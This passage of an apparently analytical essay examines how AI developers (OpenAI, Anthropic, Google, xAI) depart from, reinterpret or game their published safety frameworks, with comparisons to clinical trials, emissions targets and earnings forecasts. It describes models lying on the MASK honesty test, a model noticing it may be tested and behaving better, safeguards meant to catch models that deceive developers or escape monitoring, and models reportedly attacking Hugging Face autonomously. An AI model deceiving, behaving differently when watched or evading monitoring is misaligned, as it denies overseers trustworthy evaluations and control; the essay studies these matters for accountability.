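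OpenAI may already have been ignoring the promise. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for the o3-mini model gave a fine-tuning result for the earlier GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. If the Financial Times was right, a watchdog could have compared the safety reports with the 2023 promise and found the original departure months before the promise disappeared.

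OpenAI did carry out fine-tuning tests when it prepared to release the weights of gpt-oss-120b, in which it tried to make the model more dangerous and took advice from outside reviewers. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR believed OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six that it considered most urgent.

### Anthropic narrows its security standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is supposed to protect its model weights from theft by criminal hackers, among others, and by some of its own employees. The company's policy of 14 May 2025 changed a footnote to exclude more insiders from that standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting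 access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic said it had chosen the higher standard as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed it.

Anthropic said it narrowed the standard because it thought a biological attack was more likely to involve many people tricking the model into helping than an employee stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. It was also more worried that models capable of AI research would sabotage the company's work from within than that someone would steal them.

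Anthropic made the revision openly, with an explanation and a redline. It had earlier promised to publish each new version before it took effect and to log the differences. Critics had noticed the change by the day after the launch. Some people still called the revision quiet because it came so late and Anthropic described it as "minor".

How minor the change was depends on how many people can request access, and the policy gives no number. The change may also matter for theft by outsiders, because a hacker who takes over the account of an employee with access to the weights can do much of what that employee can. A company that doesn't defend against such employees may therefore be easier for hackers to steal from.

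Critics also suspected that Anthropic's security would have failed the old standard, but outsiders can't tell from a redline whether it would have. The edit would look the same whether Anthropic had met the standard and decided it was needlessly expensive or had discovered a gap the week before the launch.

Anthropic had disclosed another change less prominently. In 2023 it promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that ASL-4 still had no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic's summary of the March 2025 revision, on its policy page, mentions a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. Only the changelog at the back of the policy says that Anthropic had dropped the promise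 to define each level's tests in advance.

Even here the company had a partial defence. By May 2025 it had published the abilities it expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, such as enabling a team of junior biologists to approach the work of a world-class state weapons programme, but it had left the safeguards themselves for a later update. Whether it had "defined ASL-4" depends on whether the promise referred to the abilities or the safeguards.

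### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable.

For a model at this level, the framework calls for safeguards against misalignment if the company uses the model widely internally. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against their intentions. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without human direction), and that GPT-5.3-Codex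 had not shown this. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it.

The dispute is over how to read two adjacent columns of a table, one describing each risk and the next listing the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could let a model escape the company's monitoring. The safeguards column doesn't include that condition. The critics read it literally and conclude that every model rated High needs the safeguards. OpenAI interprets the safeguards as a response to the risk in the neighbouring column, and concludes that a model that can't pose the risk doesn't need them.

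The critics' reading is more natural, because a company that wanted to limit a duty would normally put the limit next to the duty. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's account of several such cases. Gallagher also reports that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the system card that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

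But OpenAI seems to have passed over an easier way to comply. An appendix to the framework lists claims a developer could use to show that a misaligned model is under control, and one is that the model lacks the autonomy to do severe harm. OpenAI could have accepted that the duty applied and offered its autonomy tests as the safeguard. This would not have satisfied everyone, since AI Lab Watch had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in 2025 that some of the suggested tests were poor and that an unspecified selection of the claims would be enough. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

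The ambiguity could help OpenAI rely on SB 53's good-faith exception in court, even if the critics are right about the text. Gallagher points out that no independent body outside the courts can settle such a dispute before a model ships. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar gap, because the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer if the wording was unintentionally ambiguous.

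The argument resumed in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had reportedly worked by themselves for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project asked where the safeguards were now. Several experts went further, telling Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*) that the models seemed to have crossed the "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it specified strong enough safeguards.

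A model reaches that threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Johnston thought a plain reading covered the July attack, but he conceded that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough for the first test. The attack seems to fit the second test better, but OpenAI could argue that the target wasn't well defended or that the method wasn't new, since the framework gives no measure of either.

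OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the standard, but it promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. In September it presented GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, so it presumably judged that the July models had not reached that level.

### Google's Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

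The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think. By Gallagher's account, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on 3.1 Pro from the start, and that people had therefore used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

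Gallagher's inference is plausible, but the scores alone don't prove it. A model can do much better on puzzles if it has more time to reason, and skill at puzzles isn't the same as a dangerous ability. But a jump from 31% to 85% is surely a "material increase in performance", so the promise to evaluate probably applied whichever model was running. Google says it kept that promise, but only its internal test records could show whether it did.

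### From noticing to proving

A developer that departs from its criterion has three chances to get away with it. The departure may leave no public trace, nobody may notice the trace, or the developer may have a good enough answer. Let *v* be the chance that there is a visible trace, *n* the chance that someone notices it if there is one, and *e* the chance that the accusation then survives the developer's reply. The chance of being caught is

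*p* = *v* × *n* × *e*.

Suppose, again using invented figures, that half of all departures leave a trace, watchdogs notice 90% of those, and 30% of the accusations stick. The developer's chance of being caught is then 13.5%, barely above the level at which the developer in the earlier example would rather wait than expand. If watchdogs noticed every trace, the chance would rise only to 15%. If they still noticed 90% but the developer had written its criteria clearly enough for 60% of accusations to stick, it would rise to 27%.

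People found the missing changelog entry in a day, but nobody outside OpenAI can prove what its framework meant by "in conjunction with". We can't tell from these cases how often watchdogs miss a departure, because one that everyone missed wouldn't be among them.

### What followed

| Case | Kind of departure | Public and official response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fine-tuning tests, April 2025 | Revision left out of the changelog | Criticism in the press, mixed with praise for the rest of the update |
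| Anthropic's insiders, May 2025 | Revision logged and explained | Criticism online after the launch |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Dispute over meaning | Public allegation of lawbreaking; the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Dispute over what Google did | Questions and an article from The Midas Project |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | Announced revision | Criticism at the time and a public statement in November |
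| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Dispute over whether a threshold was crossed | Wide press coverage; a lawsuit by California in November |

The two revisions of spring 2025 came before SB 53 took effect, so California could not have fined either company under it. By 2026 it could, but it would first have to win the argument about the table to fine OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack doesn't depend on that argument. If the state wins its claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, OpenAI would face real consequences for a departure.

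It is hard to tell whether any company lost customers over these disputes. People choose a model mainly for its price and quality, and none of the disputes made a model work less well. A business customer that left over a footnote about insiders would probably not announce it.

Anthropic's announced change drew the most organised response. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people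 who usually want faster AI development. Six days later, the center's *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures.

The statement shows that people can hold a dropped promise against a company nine months later, even when the company announced and explained the change. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so a damaged reputation could be expensive. But the main complaint was about racing, and many signatories might have signed even if Anthropic had never promised to pause. Any effect on investors or customers would take longer than a few weeks to see.

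SB 53 gave Anthropic little reason to keep its promise to pause. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, the company published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. This document is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it sets out levels of risk without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so dropping the pause from it probably broke no law. Gallagher adds that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the framework would probably find that it had complied.

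### Clinical trials

Medicine has used advance publication for much longer. Before a clinical trial begins, the researchers list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, in a public register. If they later report a different outcome because it looks better, anyone can see the change by comparing the paper with the register. Switching outcomes in this way closely resembles a developer choosing its test after seeing the results.

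Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified in advance. Whenever they found a change that the paper didn't declare, they sent the journal a letter correcting the record and tracked what happened to it.

| Finding | Result |
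|---|---|
| Trials checked | 67 |
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a letter | 58 (87%) |
| Main outcomes correctly reported, on average | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported, on average | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial |
| Letters the journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |
| Typical delay before publication | 99 days |

Registration made the departures easy to find but didn't prevent them, and the journals didn't reliably correct them. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA published none of the letters, although all five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. Some editors misunderstood the rules, and others disputed the project's findings.

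AI developers face weaker formal checks than the researchers in these trials. An independent body holds the trial register and dates each entry, while developers host their own frameworks. Registered outcomes are also usually more specific than a phrase like "well-defended target". A journal can at least print a correction without the researchers' consent, but an AI developer needs no editor's approval for a release. On the other hand, the researchers in most of these trials had little reason to expect that anyone would check, whereas a leading AI developer knows that The Midas Project and several reporters will read its next framework the day it appears.

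The project had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so its results don't show how much worse the reporting would have been without registers. They are evidence against the idea that publication alone ensures compliance, but not evidence that publication has no effect.

### Emissions targets that expired

Companies' climate targets are a better test of whether outsiders punish departures, since companies set these targets themselves, announce them publicly and are usually free to miss them. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Nature Climate Change, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets, and another 31% stopped reporting on them without giving an outcome. If all the companies that stopped reporting also missed their targets, about four in ten failed.

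The researchers found no significant fall in the share prices or environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets. Press coverage of these companies didn't become noticeably more negative, and shareholders didn't file more environmental proposals. Yet both coverage and ratings had improved when companies first announced the targets.

Companies lost almost nothing when caught missing their emissions targets, so even perfect detection would not have deterred them. Most still reported meeting their targets, but some may have chosen easy ones, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020.

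The finding probably applies best to small promises with distant deadlines, such as a developer's pledge to finish a security project within two years, and less well to a major release. Few reporters could follow 1,041 climate targets, but only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, and a launch is an obvious time to check them. A missed emissions target also has no identifiable victim, whereas if a robotaxi hit someone on a freeway after missing its published limit, a lawyer could cite the broken promise on the victim's behalf.

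### Counting violations can punish openness

Outsiders can only catch a company breaking a promise if it has published one. Suppose one developer publishes 20 specific promises and breaks two, while another publishes none and takes more risks. A list of violations would show two for the first and none for the second. If customers and reporters judge companies by such lists, the safest way to keep a clean record is to promise nothing, or to promise something too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

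The objection is partly right about the existing cases. Gallagher calls Anthropic's original policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made, and Anthropic has received some of the heaviest criticism for weakening it. Anthropic's redlines and list of shortfalls also made the critics' work easier. When xAI released a model that exceeded the company's limit on dishonesty, the breach was easy to catch because xAI had published the limit as a number.

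Watchdogs can reduce the problem by counting silence as a failure when a company has promised to publish. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would adopt policies on severe risks. The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen and found that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept that promise. A company could not score well just because it had no framework to violate. Reporters sometimes treat silence as a failure too. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, Goldman and Kahn covered the missing report alongside the changes to the company's framework.

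A fair comparison would also credit stronger promises, so that a company that tries to meet a demanding standard and narrowly misses ranks above one that meets an empty standard. Someone would have to judge how demanding each standard is, which is harder and more contestable than counting breaches. Grading companies on their failure to publish works only where they have accepted the same duty to publish. Robotaxi companies have no equivalent of the Seoul promise, so a count of broken thresholds would currently be zero for Waymo and Tesla, which keep their thresholds private.

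## Whether a public criterion invites gaming

A developer can game its own test by passing it without becoming any safer. People who want criteria kept internal often predict that publication will encourage this. Schools hide exam questions for a similar reason, because students who have seen them may learn only the answers.

Unlike a student taking an exam, a developer that writes its own criterion knows it whether or not it is published. The robotaxi company can tune its cars to avoid the kind of stop it counts just as easily if it keeps the limit of five private. So it isn't obvious how publishing the criterion could make gaming worse.

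### What publication adds

Publishing a criterion makes passing it more valuable to the company. If the internal limit is five stops and the cars make eight, managers can quietly waive it. A public limit is harder to waive, and meeting it impresses customers and officials. The company then has a reason to set a limit it already meets, to measure its cars on quiet roads, or to decide that the limit doesn't cover this expansion.

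In the earlier example, waiting cost the company $40 million and breaking its published criterion had an expected cost of $60 million, so it waited. Suppose it can instead redefine "unjustified" so that three of the eight stops no longer count. This costs $1 million in staff time and has a 5% chance of causing the same $300 million loss, for an expected cost of $16 million. The company will therefore game the criterion. Waiting would be cheaper only if the chance of that loss were above 13%.

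Without publication, the same company would have expanded anyway, because breaking an internal criterion had an expected cost of only $9 million. The cars reach the freeway equally early either way. Gaming adds a reassuring number that people shouldn't trust, which does harm if a city official relaxes because of it. On the other hand, an engineer who reads the new definition of "unjustified" can object to it.

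### What economists say about secret tests

Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out when an examiner should announce what a test will cover. He compared this to catching speeding drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 police officers each watch one mile of a 100-mile road. A driver gains $20 by speeding over a mile, and the fine is $100. If the officers hide, the expected fine is $10 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce the officers' locations, drivers at least slow down on those 10 miles.

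With 30 officers, the police should hide them. The expected fine for speeding is then $30 a mile, so drivers slow down on all 100 miles, whereas announcing the officers' locations would slow them on only 30. Secrecy works when the examiner can test enough, or punish hard enough, to make people prepare for everything.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, studied a worker with two tasks who knows better than his employer which one is easier for him. If he knows exactly how the employer will reward each task, he puts too much effort into the easier one. The employer can get him to work on both by not telling him which task will count more, since he would rather not stake his pay on one. But the worker dislikes the uncertainty, and the employer has to pay him for bearing it. Secrecy is most useful when the employer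 badly needs both tasks done.

Secrecy can also make people too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams considered a regulator that uses a model to test whether banks could survive a crisis. Banks that know the model can buy assets whose risks it understates, but banks that don't know it may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the secret test easier, but sometimes revealing part of the model works better, for example when a shortage of capital would do little damage.

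The US Federal Reserve faces this choice. It uses stress tests to help set how much capital the largest banks must hold, and for years it kept important details of its models secret. Banking groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish full documentation of its models and to take public comments on major model changes and each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the plan because he thought it would weaken the tests. In February 2026 the board froze the banks' stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could consider the comments before calculating new requirements.

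A public test can fail badly even if nobody games it. An earlier American stress test, for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, used a model that the regulator had published in full, yet it failed to detect the coming losses. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blamed a scenario that was too mild and a model that the regulator never updated.

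### When the examiner is also the examined

In all of these papers, someone other than the tested party sets the test. Most of their case for secrecy doesn't apply when a developer tests itself, because the developer already knows its own limit and secrecy gives it no reason to prepare for everything. Secrecy also doesn't make the developer too cautious, since a robotaxi company that knows its limit won't stay out of a suitable city for fear of failing a test it can't see.

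Some of the case for secrecy still applies inside a large company, where the people who build the system may not be the people who test it. A safety team might hide its 400 simulated lane closures from the engineers who train the driving software, because engineers who had seen the simulations could train the software to pass them. The team could still publish the limit of five stops without revealing which lane closures the cars will face. Waymo could likewise publish the targets it keeps private without revealing its test scenarios.

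An outside examiner with its own questions is in the position the economists describe, and has good reason to hide the questions but less reason to hide the pass mark.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published an unusually precise criterion, and its own documents show how it applied it. In a risk management framework dated 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

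MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester first puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, then asks in a neutral setting what it believes, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

By this definition, a model can improve its score without becoming more honest. Suppose it has consistent beliefs on 80% of the questions and lies on five-eighths of those, which gives a dishonesty rate of 50%. If it later has consistent beliefs on only 70% of the questions and still lies on five-eighths of those, the rate falls to about 44%.

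xAI chose a limit that its leading model already met. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which has the same date as the framework, gives a rate of 43%. xAI got this result with instructions to be honest in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts before each conversation. It said that these instructions sharply reduced deception, but did not give the rate without them.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, which xAI had released anyway. The company said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". It did not mention its own limit. In the same document, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said it had therefore run most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

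Gallagher interprets xAI as saying that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, and replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts as an agent. The sentence that sets the limit makes no exception for coding models. xAI could have written an exception six days earlier, when it must have known that the model was coming. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch had spotted the violation.

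A month later, xAI released a model that was also over the limit in one of its two modes. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Again xAI did not mention the limit, though it advised customers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on. xAI's later *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives 49% with reasoning and 46% without.

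In December 2025, xAI kept the limit in a new framework that it wrote to comply with California's SB 53 (xAI, 2025). The next result, 27% in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), was much better than Grok 4's 43%, but the company had used "a modified version" of MASK and did not describe the modifications. It still put the two results side by side, as if they were comparable.

| Model | Date of report | Reported dishonesty rate | Conditions |
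|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Instructions to be honest |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Same evaluation as Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | No instructions to be honest |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | The system prompt customers get |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK; one of two modes tested |

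The framework of xAI (2026), in force from 30 June, removed the limit. It has no numerical threshold for lying or anything else, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI still tests its models for lying, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) both include a test called MASK-Rectified. The name suggests that xAI or someone else corrected faulty questions, which would be a good reason to change a test. But a result on the new version is weak evidence of whether a model would have met the old limit.

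The limit was also a weak safeguard to begin with. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. Few people would call a model honest if it lied on 49% of the questions, but it would meet the limit.

### What the scores say about intent

These documents show that xAI released models whose scores were over its published limit, but not that it manipulated any score. If xAI had wanted to hide the 71.9%, it could have left out that test, as it left out its tests of political bias, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) for the same model.

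xAI's reporting on Grok 4 Fast is evidence against manipulation. xAI reported that a few lines telling the model to be truthful would have cut its dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. It released the model without those lines and put the higher rates in its table. A company determined to look good would probably have added the lines and reported the lower rates.

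Grok 4.1's 49% looks more suspicious because it is so close to the limit, though an honest developer's model can also score 49%. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the model's true rate may have been over the limit. xAI did not say how many times it ran the test. If it had published 100 such results, with many just under 50% and hardly any just over, that would be good evidence of gaming, but a handful of results is too few to show such a pattern.

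An innocent mistake can also make a developer's results look better than they are. In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI admitted that its earlier tests of whether models refuse harmful requests had used only the English prompts, although it had described the tests as multilingual. Grok 4 had answered almost none of the harmful requests in those tests, while Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% in the corrected one. Outsiders could not have found the error from the published scores.

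xAI's other numerical limit shows how much can depend on an unstated condition. It required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In what seems to be a similar test, the filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests about biology, but 20% when the request included an attempt to trick it. Some of those requests may still have met with a refusal from the model itself. Whether the system met the limit could depend on whether tricks count, and the framework didn't specify this.

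### Running the test until it passes

A developer can also benefit from luck. Suppose a model's true dishonesty rate is 53%, the limit is 50%, and each run of the test uses 1,000 independent questions. The model will lie 530 times per run on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. It passes if it lies 499 times or fewer, which happens in about 3% of runs. If the developer runs the test ten times on fresh questions and reports only the best result, the model has about a one in four chance of passing.

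Luck helps much less if every run uses the same questions. Suppose the model always lies on 430 of them, never lies on 370, and lies half the time on the other 200. Its average is still 530, but the standard deviation is only about 7, because most of its answers never change. It would pass about one run in 100,000, so ten runs would hardly help.

Changing the test conditions is therefore a more promising way to game MASK than repeating the test. For Grok 4 Fast, turning on reasoning lowered the score by 16 percentage points, and adding instructions to be honest lowered it by another 26. A developer that tries several reasonable settings and reports the best may believe it has found the right way to run the test. Aurora's staff, who scored their own safety case, had similar room for judgement when they decided whether a claim was complete.

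### Pressure to find a model harmless

Anthropic's old policy created a related temptation, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds could have forced the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments.

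Karnofsky was well placed to see the pressure, and his account of it is unflattering to his employer. But he also used it to argue for the change he wanted, and outsiders can't check his view that every call was reasonable. The pressure would have mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous, as it was for biological weapons by early 2026. In such a case, someone could lean slightly towards the convenient answer without ever making a call that looks unreasonable.

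Publication wasn't the only cause, since a strict internal rule with the same consequences would also have made people reluctant to say that a model had crossed the line. But if the rule had been private, leaders could have admitted among themselves that the model was dangerous and decided to carry on. With a public rule, they could carry on without breaking it only by finding that the model was below the threshold. Leaders are therefore tempted to misjudge the evidence instead of ignoring the rule, and misjudgement is harder to notice, even for the people doing it.

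Zvi Mowshowitz relays another critic's reply that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when the result might require a pause, its attempt to govern itself has failed. This is a good argument for having someone else do the measuring, but a weaker one for keeping the old policy, under which Anthropic would have continued to measure its own models.

Public goals can distort work as well as judgement. Anthropic concentrated on stopping thieves from copying its model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this took effort from less glamorous security work that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He also saw publication help. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

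### Companies that forecast their own earnings

Earnings forecasts provide a larger body of evidence. A company's managers choose and publish a profit forecast, then later help calculate the actual profit. They have some freedom in that calculation because profit depends on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. If a company forecast a profit of $100 million but is on track to report $97 million, it can meet the forecast by estimating that customers will pay $3 million more of their bills.

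Ron Kasznik (1999), in *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management*, studied companies that published annual earnings forecasts. Those in danger of falling short tended to have unusually favourable accounting adjustments, which suggests that managers raised reported earnings to bring them closer to the forecasts. Kasznik inferred this by comparing the adjustments with a statistical model's estimate of normal ones, because managers don't disclose which adjustments they make to meet a forecast.

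Companies can do more harm by changing what they do than by changing how they report it. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. A robotaxi company whose published criterion counts awkward stops could similarly move engineers from a rare but deadly problem to reducing those stops.

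But in *Short-term Earnings Guidance and Accrual-based Earnings Management* (2014), Andrew Call and colleagues found that companies that issued quarterly earnings forecasts managed their earnings less than other companies, and that regular forecasters did so less than occasional ones. Kasznik's result might have suggested the opposite. Perhaps companies that forecast often set more realistic targets, or attract investors who watch them closely. Companies with nothing to hide may also be more willing to forecast, in which case publication would explain little of the difference.

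Kasznik's companies resemble a developer that publishes a threshold and finds shortly before a launch that it will miss it. The companies had auditors and detailed accounting rules to restrain them, and AI developers have much less of either. But investors often react within hours when a company misses a forecast by a few cents. A developer that narrowly misses a safety threshold may face no such punishment, which would give it less reason to cheat.

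### Making a criterion harder to game

A developer can remove much of its freedom to game a limit by specifying the test procedure when it publishes the limit. For xAI, this would have meant stating which products and modes the limit covered, what the system prompt would be, how many times it would run the test and what it would do with the results. It would then have been clear whether Grok 4 Fast's 63% broke the limit or fell outside its scope.

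A fixed procedure doesn't stop a developer from choosing an easy one, and it makes bad tests harder to repair. If a third of a test's questions are faulty, the developer should replace them. To avoid confusion, it could run both versions of the test on the same model and publish both scores. If xAI had done this for Grok 4.20, readers would know how much of the fall from 43% to 27% came from the model and how much from the modified test.

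Held-out tests, whose questions the developer hasn't seen, make it harder to train a model to the test. *The MASK Benchmark* announced the release of 1,000 public scenarios, which any developer could include in its training data by accident or on purpose. An outside body could write new questions of the same kind and keep them private, while the developer still published its limit.

Such questions don't stay secret forever, because the developer can record them if the outside body sends them to a model running on the developer's servers. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little about the questions each time, and a developer that tests 50 versions of a model may end up choosing the one that happens to suit them. Other outsiders can't see the questions, so they have to trust that they are good.

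Having an outsider measure the model also deals with favourable scoring and convenient exceptions. Microsoft ran its own tests on xAI's coding model, *Grok Code Fast 1*, before offering it to customers. On its page about the model, Microsoft disclosed that it was less safe than others offered in the same way and advised customers to run their own tests, but it still offered the model. Outside testing can warn customers, but it keeps a model off the market only if the tester or someone else has the power to block it.

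The tester also needs the version of the model that will be released. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to audit for deception, but did not include their findings in its report. A model can change a great deal before release. It may also behave better if it recognises a test. In xAI's own audits, Grok 4.20's output mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and the model may have recognised this possibility more often without mentioning it. A model could therefore pass a test of honesty by behaving better than it normally does, even if neither the developer nor the evaluator had done anything wrong.

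Reporting every run removes the advantage of picking the best one. If the model with a true rate of 53% goes through ten runs of 1,000 fresh questions, the combined result will almost certainly be between 52% and 54%, and has practically no chance of falling below 50%. But developers test many versions of a model during training, and an outsider can't tell how many runs a developer has left out. An auditor with access to the developer's computer records would have to check. The developer and auditor would also need to agree on what counts as a run, including whether a test that crashed halfway does.

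A simpler precaution is to require a margin. If models had to score 47% or less to show that they were under 50%, the model with a true rate of 53% would have less than a 0.1% chance of passing at least one of ten independent runs. Grok 4.1 would have failed with reasoning and passed without it. However, some acceptable models would also fail. A model with a true rate of 48% would fail most of its tests, so its developer would have to improve it, use more questions or explain why it was releasing a model that had failed.

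## Whether publication makes criteria harder to tighten

In April 2026, xAI's newest model took a modified test and scored far below the company's published limit on dishonesty. The company could have lowered the limit, but removed it two months later.

People who want criteria kept internal worry that a developer will hesitate to tighten a public rule, though it would tighten a private one as soon as it learned of a reason to. Supporters of publication worry more about loosening, and expect publicity to discourage it. Publication could have both effects, because a public rule is harder for a company to change in either direction.

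### Why a developer might hesitate

Suppose the robotaxi company approved freeway trips after counting four unjustified stops, when its limit was five. A year later, its engineers want to lower the limit to three. If the company published its results, anyone can see that the fleet it approved would have failed the new test. A lawyer for someone hurt on the freeway in the meantime will ask why the cars were there. The company may have a good answer, such as new data on what happens behind a stopped car, but it would not have needed one if both limits had been private.

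A company whose cars make only one such stop can lower its limit and boast about it. Companies close to the limit face the embarrassment, and a stricter rule would make the most difference for them.

A stricter rule can also be a mistake. Under the Poisson model, lowering the limit from five to three cuts the pass rate of a fleet with 1.5 stops per 100,000 miles from 24% to 6%, but it raises the failure rate of a good fleet, with 0.6 stops, from 8% to 35%. Engineers under pressure to avoid stops might also make the cars less likely to brake for real hazards. The company would then want to restore the old limit, and would have to announce that it was relaxing a safety rule.

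Let *q* be the chance that the stricter rule is right, *B* its benefit if so, *c* the monthly cost if it is wrong, and *m* the number of months the company would need to reverse it. Tightening pays when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *c* × *m*.

Suppose *q* is 60%, *B* is $5 million and *c* is $1 million. If managers can reverse an internal rule in two months, tightening it has an expected gain of $2.2 million. If a public rule takes a year to reverse, tightening it has an expected loss of $1.8 million. With these figures, the company will tighten a rule only if it can undo a mistake within seven and a half months.

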